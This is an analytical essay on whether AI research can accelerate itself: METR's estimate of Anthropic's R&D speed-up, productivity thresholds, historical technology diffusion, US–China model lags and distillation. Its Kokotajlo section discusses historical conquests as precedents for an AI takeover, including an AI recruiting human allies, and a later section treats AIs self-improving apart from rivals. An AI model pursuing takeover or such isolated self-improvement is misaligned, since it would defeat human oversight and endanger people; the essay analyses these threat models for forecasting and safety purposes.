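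AI companies can avoid waiting for factories by improving software on the chips they already have. But their computing power is then fixed, so progress can keep accelerating only if σ for experiments is high enough. Otherwise they need more chips, and the pace of construction limits the whole loop.

### Ceilings, and results that are easy to check

Ord lists several ceilings that could stop an intelligence explosion well below the limits of intelligence itself. Silicon chips may be far less efficient than physics allows, neural networks may be far from the best way to use those chips, and the available training data may leave out knowledge that people never wrote down. Different explosions could therefore end at different levels, and an AI that had stopped improving might still be far from perfect.

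A ceiling may also affect the early pace, depending on how progress slows as AI approaches it. In the simplest equation for levelling off, AI at 1 per cent of its ceiling still grows 99 per cent as fast as it would without one, so if the ceiling were a million times the starting level, AI could improve 10,000-fold before growth slowed by 1 per cent. Davidson and Houlden instead assume that returns to research decline steadily with each doubling, which is why acceleration ends so early in their central case.

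The limits on performance may also differ between abilities. Much recent progress comes from training AI on problems where a computer can check the result, for example by running a program to see whether it works. Ord suggests that performance may level off where no such check exists, even with unlimited computing power.

AI could end up with what Cunningham and colleagues call narrow capabilities, mainly in improving algorithms. They also suggest that AI might get better at only some kinds of algorithmic improvement, which would slow the feedback loop itself. For example, a company can quickly check whether a change makes training faster, but it is much harder to judge which of several untested ideas deserves months of computing time.

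If AI can't learn this kind of judgement, people will continue to limit the speed of AI research, and acceleration will stop once the easily checked improvements run out. If skill at checkable problems carries over to judgement, or AI can learn judgement from records of which past ideas succeeded, the current lack of judgement would only delay the acceleration.

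## How much AI speeds up AI research so far

AI already does much of the routine work of building its successors. By May 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that the company added to its main codebase. But this figure doesn't measure the strength of the feedback loop, which depends on how much more research a company gets done when its AI improves by a given amount.

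### More code and more research

The quantity to measure is how much a company's research effort rises when it switches to a slightly better AI model and keeps the same staff and computers, but most published figures measure something easier.

Marina Favaro and Jack Clark collected many of these figures in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. They say this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality. Some of the extra work would also never have been done by people. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to do this, but that doesn't mean Anthropic saved four years of labour.

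Writing code faster also helps only with the coding part of research. Anthropic reports that people now struggle to review code as fast as Claude produces it.

The share of tasks that AI does can make the speedup sound larger than it is. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. If AI took over 26 per cent of people's existing work and they spent the time saved on the rest, they would get about 35 per cent more done.

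Benchmark scores measure research output less directly. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks the new model to make the program faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The test is useful for comparing models with people, but the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the original program was, so the result doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times as fast.

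METR's time horizons have a similar limitation, because they show which pieces of work a company could hand to AI but not how much sooner its research would finish. According to Anthropic, the horizons were doubling about every four months by mid-2026, having previously doubled every seven. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon was about an hour and a half in early 2025, Claude Opus 4.6's was 12 hours a year later, and METR put Mythos Preview's at 16 hours or more. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that progress was still rapid in November but had become harder to measure.

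### A threshold of 15 per cent

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how large the gain in research effort would have to be for AI progress to keep speeding up without more researchers or chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into a single scale. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

Suppose that each extra point raises research effort by x per cent. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year, so Cunningham and colleagues assume that 1 per cent more research effort eventually makes algorithms 1 per cent more efficient. They also find that 1 per cent more training compute goes with a rise of about 0.065 points on the index, and assume that more efficient algorithms have the same effect. One extra point therefore leads to a further 0.065 × x points.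 Progress sustains its own acceleration if that is more than one point:

x > 1 / 0.065 ≈ 15 per cent

In other words, research effort has to double about every 4.5 points.

They compare this threshold with what has happened since February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. At that time, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. Spreading a fourfold gain over 16 points gives:

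ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.087, or about 9 per cent per point

At this rate, research effort doubles every 8 points. For the average over the whole period to be 15 per cent, AI would have had to make staff nearly 12 times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress was probably not yet self-sustaining, but that the feedback loop was getting stronger.

The threshold itself is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how quickly algorithms improve. The lower ones cover only the first stage of training, and the highest covers the whole process. If research effort grows threefold a year in every case, the threshold changes as follows:

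| Yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency | Extra research effort needed per point |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18% |
| 3-fold (the value they use) | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 13% |
| 10-fold | 7% |

Under the highest estimate, a gain of 9 per cent per point would be enough. But research effort may also be growing faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding agents had risen 100-fold in six months. If effort is growing faster than threefold and algorithms aren't improving faster to match, each unit of effort achieves less and the threshold is higher.

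### The fourfold estimate

The fourfold figure comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams. They estimated how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with no AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The median estimate was about four times as much. Anthropic expects that the true gain was somewhat smaller.

People are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. In a randomised trial that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them faster. METR has since found signs that newer models do speed programmers up, but METR (2026) no longer considers the trial's design reliable. Technical workers in its May 2026 survey reported a gain of between 1.4 and 2 times. METR (2026) considered an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff weak evidence, partly because the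 sample was small and the answer options were too coarse.

Even an accurate figure for people's productivity would overstate the gain in research effort, because research also needs computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of training a model. If people's work contributes a third of research effort and σ, the elasticity of substitution, is 1, making people four times as productive raises research effort by only about 60 per cent, or 3 per cent per point when compounded. The calculation also combines two AI models, since the staff were rating Mythos Preview and the 16 points refer to Opus 4.8.

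The average over the whole period is a poor guide to what the newest models add, because the recent gain could be much larger. Suppose the first eight points added nothing to research effort and the next eight brought the entire fourfold increase. The average would still be 9 per cent per point, but the recent gain would be 17 per cent, which is above the threshold. If people's work accounts for only a third of research effort, the recent gain would be about 6 per cent. A rising gain is plausible, because a model may become far more useful once it can finish a research task by itself.

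### METR's study of Anthropic

More direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They consider this estimate very uncertain, and wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

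The main published evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR includes models from all developers, the estimate falls to 1.4. METR suggests the index may have understated how capable Anthropic's earlier models were, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

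METR guesses that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, so AI alone might be speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation. If so, software progress must have sped up by more than overall progress. If half of past progress came from software and half from computing power, as Davidson and Houlden assume, and the contribution from computing power is unchanged, software has to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double.

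Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, and METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's view was close to METR's. In August, the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and that the company considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

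The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-driven progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the study. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that models from July had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, though METR agrees the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

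### Faster progress and accelerating progress

Anthropic's threshold is about how fast progress is, while the threshold in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation is about whether progress will keep accelerating. A single jump to twice the old pace would cross Anthropic's threshold without any further acceleration. Cotra calculates that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds, but the main uncertainty is whether it will.

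The index scores give only weak evidence on this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone who looks only at public models could see a single jump with Mythos and otherwise steady progress, but argues that the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule out that reading. Including those scores does raise the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9, but a few recent models aren't enough to show whether the pace will keep rising.

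Progress has also nearly doubled in speed before without AI doing much of the research. Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, found that the best scores began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time companies turned to reinforcement learning and started training models to reason step by step. METR's comparison period starts in March 2024, so the recent acceleration comes on top of that one. But a productive new training method may have contributed to the recent acceleration too, and METR thinks that causes other than AI probably contributed in late 2025.

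Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers what METR's findings imply for each step of the feedback loop. In the first step, better AI leads to more research labour. Davidson now expects a much stronger effect here than before, because a moderate rise in index scores seems to have brought a large increase in useful labour.

The growth of computing power hasn't sped up, so progress couldn't have doubled in speed if a shortage of experiments already kept extra labour from adding much research effort. This is evidence against a σ close to zero, one of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates. In the earlier example with equal weights and a σ of 0.5, even unlimited thinking would only double research effort, so a speed-up of this size would already be close to the limit. Davidson still thinks a shortage of computing power could slow progress later. METR found no obvious bottleneck that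 would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion.

The last step is from research effort to better AI. If AI labour didn't cause the recent acceleration, something else must have made research more productive, and Davidson counts that as evidence that this step is stronger. The argument is sound only if the improvement lasts. A new training method may bring several easy gains and then no more, in which case the acceleration would be weak evidence about the returns to research afterwards.

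Davidson concludes that METR's findings are strong evidence that AI will automate AI research sooner, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. That seems about right, because continued acceleration depends on how much each further improvement adds, and the findings are about how much work AI can do now.

### Choosing what to investigate

The METR estimate covers well-defined tasks. Epoch AI similarly found that the acceleration in earlier data was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers. Research also requires choosing questions, noticing when an approach is failing and judging which results to trust. There are now several tests of whether AI can do these things.

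Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of how to use a weak model to supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing power. They designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The resulting method also didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

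In another test, Anthropic looked at 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn. It gave various models the work up to that point, asked them what to do next, and had a separate copy of Claude compare their answers with the researcher's choice. The best model from November 2025 did better than the researcher 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. This improvement is evidence of better judgement, but the 64 per cent doesn't mean that Claude chooses better than Anthropic's researchers in general, because Anthropic selected moments when the researcher had chosen badly. In 127 cases where the researcher's choice was good, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 per cent of the time.

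Results on other research tasks are mixed. Cunningham and colleagues summarise tests that AI companies have published with their new models. The models generally beat people at optimisation problems, even when people have 8 to 40 hours, but seldom solve complex debugging problems. Cunningham and colleagues warn that the gains from optimisation could soon diminish once AI has found the easy ones. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

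AI can sometimes carry out a small research project from start to finish. Chan and colleagues cite an early demonstration in which an automated system chose its own research questions, tested them and wrote a paper on the results. Reviewers for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference accepted the paper. *Can LLMs generate novel research ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2025) found that experts rated AI's ideas highly compared with people's. But *Why LLMs aren't scientists yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026), which describes four attempts at autonomous research, found weaknesses both in choosing ideas and in carrying them out.

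METR's November update also included tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning has brought large gains in programming and mathematics, but it is harder to use for skills such as choosing a research direction, where success is hard to define or slow to confirm. AI's success in mathematics is therefore better evidence about the checkable parts of AI research than about this kind of judgement.

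These results help explain how AI can speed up a company's research while being poor at doing research alone. Favaro and Clark argue that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that major new ideas arrive years apart. If people spend most of their time choosing directions and AI does the rest, each person can direct far more work than before. This could make progress several times as fast even if AI never became good at choosing directions. But as AI speeds up the other work, progress depends more on those choices, so each further improvement in AI would add less unless its judgement also improved.

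## How technological leads have been lost and kept

Whether faster research at one AI company leaves its rivals behind depends partly on how quickly they can copy its results. Economists call the spread of a technology from its developers to others "diffusion". Followers can buy the machines, copy designs from publications or finished products, hire people who already know how to make them, or steal the plans. They also benefit from knowing that the technology works and which approaches failed, both of which the leader had to discover for itself.

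### Britain's textile machinery

For decades, Britain tried to keep other countries from getting its textile machinery. Parliament restricted the emigration of skilled workers until 1824 and the export of machinery until 1843. But in 1789 Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, sailed to the United States after memorizing the design of the mill's spinning machines. Within about a year he had rebuilt them in Rhode Island with a local merchant's money. William Cockerill, a mechanic from Lancashire, began building wool-spinning machines in what is now Belgium around 1800. Francis Cabot Lowell, a Boston merchant, toured British mills, then returned home and developed a power loom with a mechanic.

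The bans may have slowed these rivals, but Belgium, France, Germany and the United States all industrialised during the nineteenth century. American income per person overtook Britain's soon after 1900.

Britain lost its lead over the United States, but much of the world fell further behind Britain. According to the economics blog ChatGDP, income per person in Britain was about 5 times as high as in Mali in 1800 and is about 25 times as high today. (The 1800 figure is rough because it uses estimates for West Africa in place of missing data for Mali.) Secrecy can't explain why the United States caught up and Mali didn't, since British firms were free to sell their machines abroad after 1843.

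### What a follower needs first

By 1910, mills in many countries used much the same cotton machinery, but their output per worker differed widely. The economic historian Gregory Clark calculated in 1987 that one New England mill worker did as much as 2.3 German workers or nearly six in Greece, Japan, India or China. He found that differences in technology, management and training didn't explain the gap and attributed it to local culture, which explains little. The disadvantage wasn't permanent everywhere, and by the mid-1930s Japan exported more cotton cloth than Britain.

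A new machine may also not be worth buying where wages are low. ChatGDP gives the example of a robot that costs $50,000 a year and replaces one worker. It saves money in Seattle, where a worker costs $65,000, but not in Lilongwe, Malawi, where a worker costs $2,000. If the robot costs the same in both cities and its cost halves every three years, it becomes worthwhile in Lilongwe about 15 years after it does in Seattle. In practice the delay could be longer, because borrowing costs more in poor countries.

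Machines also depend on things that a follower may lack, such as reliable electricity, spare parts, and managers who can reorganise a firm around the machines. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, add roads for trucks and credit for buyers, and note that established interests can use politics to restrict a technology that threatens them.

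### When a technology arrives and how much people use it

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and newer technologies spread faster than older ones.

Comin and Mestieri separated when a technology arrives in a country from how intensively people then use it. If you plot the number of telephone lines relative to the size of the economy over time, the curves for different countries have much the same shape. The curve is further to the right where telephones arrived later, and lower where people use them less. Comin and Mestieri measured both differences for 25 technologies in 139 countries.

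The delay before a new technology arrives has shrunk most in poor countries. Using the same data, ChatGDP reports that the internet reached poor countries only about six years after rich ones. But the gap in how intensively countries use a technology is larger for recent inventions than for those of 200 years ago. On average, non-Western countries use a technology about half as intensively as Western ones.

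Differences in when countries got new technologies and how much they used them appear to explain much of the growth in inequality between countries. Western incomes were 1.9 times as high as those elsewhere in 1820 and 7.2 times as high in 2000. Comin and Mestieri's model reproduces about 75 per cent of that increase using only their estimates of arrival and use. Late arrival mattered most in the nineteenth century and low use in the twentieth. Comin and Mestieri don't try to explain why use diverged.

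Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that countries converge in their use of any one technology by about 4 per cent a year, which closes half of a gap in roughly 17 years. Convergence was three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925. Overall gaps can still persist, because new technologies keep opening new gaps, and countries that are slow to adopt one technology are usually slow to adopt the others.

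AI could follow the same pattern, with good models available almost everywhere but used much more heavily in some countries than in others. Sytsma similarly argues that rival powers' best models could become equally capable without their economies converging.

### Differences that have lasted since 1000 BC

In *Was the Wealth of Nations Determined in 1000 BC?* (2010), Diego Comin, William Easterly and Erick Gong recorded which technologies for farming, transport, communication, industry and war people had in the areas of today's countries in 1000 BC, AD 0 and 1500. Places that were ahead at one date tended to be ahead at the next, and technology in 1500 was a good predictor of income today.

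Technology in 1500 predicts a country's present wealth better when Comin and colleagues use the technology of the places its present population came from. Australia, for example, is rich although the people who lived there in 1500 had few of the technologies they counted. This suggests that technological knowledge, or something else that migrants bring with them, matters more than the land. Comin and colleagues suggest that each technology a society already has makes the next one easier to adopt.

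Many other causes could explain a correlation over such long periods, and a list of the technologies a society had is a crude measure of how advanced it was. There are also large exceptions, such as China, which was among the most advanced societies in 1500, was very poor by 1950, and has since caught up a great deal.

### The Soviet atomic bomb

A capable follower can catch up much faster than these averages suggest. The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, thought the Soviet Union might need up to 20 years to build one, but it tested its own in August 1949.

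The first Soviet bomb closely followed an American design that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, had passed to Soviet intelligence. American scientists had spent more than a year on a simpler plutonium bomb before discovering that it wouldn't work, and Fuchs's information helped the Soviet team avoid the same mistake. The American government had also published an official account of how it organised the project and which methods had succeeded.

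The historian David Holloway estimates that espionage saved the Soviet Union one or two years in building an atomic bomb. The stolen information helped only because the country had excellent physicists who could check and use it. Much of the remaining time went into finding uranium and building reactors, which spies could not provide.

### Conquest before the other side can copy

Even a short lead can be decisive if the leader uses it before others catch up. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, gives three historical examples. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with 168 men. Between 1510 and 1515, Afonso de Albuquerque seized Goa, Malacca and Hormuz, which gave Portugal control of much of the Indian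 Ocean trade.

Kokotajlo argues that these men were greatly outnumbered and succeeded through better weapons and ships, experience and cunning. An AI might therefore be able to take over without first becoming vastly more advanced than everyone else or building a larger economy.

Historians would object that the conquerors had a lot of help. Tens of thousands of local allies, many from Tlaxcala, fought alongside fewer than a thousand Spaniards in the final siege of the Aztec capital. Smallpox had already killed many of the city's defenders, including the emperor. Pizarro arrived at the end of an Inca civil war. Disease doesn't explain Albuquerque's victories, but the Portuguese mostly held ports and forts rather than large territories.

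The three cases also leave out failures. Spanish expeditions to Florida failed in 1521 and 1528, and Albuquerque failed to take Aden in 1513. The advantage could disappear when the other side had time to copy it. The Mapuche of southern Chile learned to fight on horseback, drove the Spanish out of most of their land after 1598, and stayed independent until the 1880s.

Kokotajlo's cases are good evidence that a small group with a moderate advantage can sometimes defeat a much larger society, especially a divided one, but not of how often this happens. An AI could also look for human allies, so the importance of allies is not entirely reassuring.

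### How far behind the followers are in AI

People often compare closed models, which are available only through the developer or its partners, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They also often compare the United States with China. The two comparisons overlap because most of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

Epoch AI measures the lag by taking the best open-weight model on a given day and finding the most recent date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better. It then averages the lag over every day in the period. *World Technology Usage Lags*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, measures lags in older technologies in much the same way, by finding how many years ago Americans used each technology as intensively as another country does now.

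Other estimates come from the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI (2026), the newsletter Interconnects (2026), and the pseudonymous analyst scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports cybersecurity figures from Britain's AI Security Institute, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also gives figures for cybersecurity.

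| Source | Comparison | Date in 2026 | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models | January–May | 4 (6 on a stricter test) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 and the best US models | April | 8 |
| Interconnects | Kimi K3 and the best US models | July | 3–5 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 and the best US models | July | 4.4–5.3 |
| Semafor | Open-weight and closed models, cybersecurity | August | 4–7 |
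| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, cybersecurity | October | 6–7 |

(DeepSeek and Moonshot, which makes Kimi, are Chinese companies.)

These lags have been fairly stable by historical standards. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. SemiAnalysis thinks the gap widens and narrows in cycles, because one company jumps ahead with a new approach and the others then learn to reproduce it.

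The size of a measured lead depends heavily on the choice of tests. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek published, DeepSeek V4 looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI included tests that weren't public, and found that DeepSeek V4 performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together. On its scale, DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. This means that if DeepSeek V4 solves half the tasks at a given difficulty, GPT-5.5 would solve about 93 per cent of them.

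Kimi K3 did well on many published benchmarks, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind the best American models at hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for those models.

Small differences in scores can also correspond to a substantial lag. Business Today (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index found the gap between the United States and China had "effectively closed", because the top American model led by only 2.7 per cent in March. But Epoch AI's estimated four-month gap was 8 points, or about 5 per cent, on a scale where the leaders scored almost 160. Such percentages mean little, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary.

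All the lags in the table measure how long ago the leader was as good as the follower is now. The follower may need longer than that to reach the leader's present level. If the follower is 8 points behind, and the leader gains 2 points a month while the follower gains 1, the leader passed the follower's level four months ago, but the follower needs eight months to reach the leader's present level. For this reason, scaling01 estimates that Chinese developers will take about 9 to 11 months to match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, although Kimi K3 was only about five months behind by the backward-looking measure.

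Developers also keep some of their best models private, so the true lag may be longer than any public test can show.

More recent figures suggest that the gap between the United States and China has grown. On an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the best Chinese model was 4 points behind the leader in January and 18 points behind in early December, according to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026). Part of this 14-point increase comes from a new version of the index, which gives more weight to unpublished questions and complex tasks. But the gap grew by 6 of those points in little more than a month, when the best American score rose by 7 and the best Chinese score by 1.

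### What AI followers copy

Chinese developers have stayed within months of the leaders with far less computing power. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how much of that disadvantage they can make up by copying.

Followers can learn a lot from published research, from researchers who change jobs, and from simply knowing that something works. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first of its models to reason step by step at length, several other companies produced similar models within months, some with much less computing power.

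But ideas and people also move from followers to leaders. Leading companies read their rivals' papers, can study their open models, and usually pay staff more. Even a follower that understands a new method immediately needs perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leader keeps improving. MiniMax and Zhipu AI also use much more computing power for experiments than for their final training runs, so copying evidently hasn't spared them most of the research.

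Distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, probably helps followers more. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. MiniMax may have obtained about 100 billion tokens this way, while about 4 billion were enough to transfer many of the reasoning skills of DeepSeek's R1 to other models. Epoch AI roughly estimates that distillation can reduce the computing power a follower needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold.

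Distillation can transfer only a narrow range of abilities. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into a very small model, that model scored 84 per cent on a mathematics test, compared with 97 per cent for R1, but only 34 per cent on difficult science questions, compared with 72 per cent for R1. Distillation also requires access to the stronger model, which its developer can restrict. A model usually needs its own practice through reinforcement learning to become good at long tasks.

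American export controls on chips resemble Britain's ban on exporting machinery, but they may be harder to evade. Slater could carry a design in his head and have local craftsmen build it, whereas making an advanced chip takes a large network of specialised suppliers. Chinese companies can still smuggle chips or rent computing power abroad, and China is developing its own chips. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years but is much less certain about later years. If the leaders' better models speed up the leaders' research, the gap could widen even if the ratio of computing power stays the same.

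## Whether an AI leader could outgrow its rivals

Copying has so far kept the best Chinese AI models within months of the best American ones. But if AI progress accelerates, a lag of a few months could mean a much larger gap in ability. The size of that gap would depend mainly on how much of the leader's progress its rivals can use.

### How a 10 per cent lead can become elevenfold

Suppose two actors start at levels 1.1 and 1.0. If both grow exponentially at the same rate, the leader always stays 10 per cent ahead. Now suppose instead that each actor's growth rate equals its own level, which is the growth equation with p = 2 and c = 1. An actor that starts at A₀ then reaches this level at time t:

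A = A₀ / (1 − A₀ × t)

At time 0.8 the leader is at 9.2 and the follower at 5, so the leader is about 1.8 times as advanced. At time 0.9 the leader is at 110 and the follower at 10, a ratio of 11. The follower is still 0.09 behind in time, as it was at the start, but the leader now advances much further in that time.

Neither actor learns anything from the other in this example. To add diffusion, let part of each actor's growth rate depend on the average of the two levels, which stands for knowledge that both can use. The rest still depends on the actor's own level. The table gives the ratio of leader to follower:

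| Weight of shared knowledge | Time 0.5 | Time 0.8 | Time 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.22 | 1.83 | 11 |
| Half | 1.15 | 1.27 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.14 |
| All | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

Progress accelerates in every row. Even when the actors share all knowledge, both are about 18 times as advanced at time 0.9 as at the start. But the leader's margin grows quickly only if it keeps most of its progress to itself. Without sharing, the leader is twice as advanced as the follower after improving tenfold. With 90 per cent sharing, it reaches that lead only after both have improved by a factor of several hundred million.

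### Whether an AI's improvements would leak

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about which row of this table AI would resemble. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, Yudkowsky expected a "fast, local increase in capability" that would take weeks or hours. Hanson objected mainly to the word "local".

Hanson argued in *Dreams of Autarky* (2001) that people who think about the future tend to imagine technologies that depend far less on the rest of the world than real ones do. Designing smaller chips keeps getting harder, for example, but the industry copes because a richer world can spend more on the problem. A small group could overtake everyone else only if progress in its field depended solely on advances in that field, and those advances were enough to dominate everything else. Hanson knew of no such technology. He added in a later restatement, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, that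 growth has been fairly steady because most innovations are tiny compared with the world economy.

During the 2008 debate, Hanson listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead, and Yudkowsky agreed with most of the list. For example, information leaks narrow the gap, and so do common standards, which make leaked information easier to use. Hanson pointed out that our form of life seems to have wiped out every other form on Earth, whereas farming and industry produced much less unequal results. He thought this was mainly because information had come to leak more easily. He therefore expected the next big jump in growth to be worldwide, unless AIs turned out to be as bad at sharing information as humans and chimpanzees are.

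Yudkowsky thought AIs might find it hard to trade knowledge and improvements. Two AIs that see the same apple could represent it in completely different ways, so neither could use the other's thoughts directly. An improvement to one AI's code might be useless in an AI with a different design. General insights would be easier to trade, but only between AIs that understood AI theory well enough to apply them, and he expected such AIs to be improving themselves rapidly already. He also observed that programmers building a new AI in 2008 hardly ever bought knowledge that another AI had learned, because it was easier to learn everything again from the data.

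Hanson replied that new technologies usually begin with many designs and then settle on a few, partly because common designs let people share improvements. He also thought AI would need so much accumulated knowledge that a loner starting from scratch would lose to a community. He called it "pure fantasy" that anyone could get human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right architecture.

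Hanson and Yudkowsky were each partly right. As Hanson expected, developers settled on a common design, the transformer, and a training method that works for one company often works for others. But developers also made enormous progress by feeding raw data into a general architecture, which is much closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind. Most of that data was human writing, so the models still inherited a lot of the knowledge that Hanson thought they would need. Training methods leak to rivals more easily than what a model has learned, because distillation transfers only some of that learning.

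Yudkowsky also argued that even if AIs shared every improvement with one another, people couldn't install those improvements in their own brains. Humanity would be like a country that can't adopt any of the new technology. Leaks between AI companies may keep any one of them from getting far ahead of the others, but they don't prevent AI from outpacing people. Hanson replied that people could still benefit through property rights. Developers worried about losing the race could also own shares in one another.

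### Improving alone or through trade

Ben Hoffman's *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* adds that an AI could pull away from its rivals by improving itself only if self-improvement were its fastest way to improve. If it could improve faster by selling its work and buying what it needs, its progress would depend on the progress of the wider economy.

In Hoffman's model, an AI's intelligence depends on software, which it writes for itself, and hardware, which it has to buy with its earnings. If the two matter equally, the AI always does best by spending half its effort on its own software and half on earning money, even if wages rise or hardware gets cheaper.

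Refusing to trade could greatly slow an AI's growth if it kept the AI from getting more hardware. Suppose intelligence equals software^0.6 × hardware^0.6, with both starting at 1. Suppose also that an AI's effort per unit of time equals its intelligence, and that each unit of effort adds one unit of software or hardware. One AI works only on its software, while another divides its effort equally between the two. They improve equally fast at first, but by time 5 the first is about 5 times as intelligent as at the start and the second is 64 times as intelligent, because the first AI's hardware never grew.

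Trade also makes it harder to outgrow everyone else, since the other side usually gains too. A small company can grow much faster than the economy for a while, as Tesla did when its revenue rose by roughly 50 per cent a year for a decade. If a company started at 0.1 per cent of the size of the world economy and kept growing at 50 per cent a year while everyone else grew at 3 per cent, it would be as large as the rest of the world combined in about 18 years. But long before then, it would run short of customers and suppliers unless they were also growing quickly.

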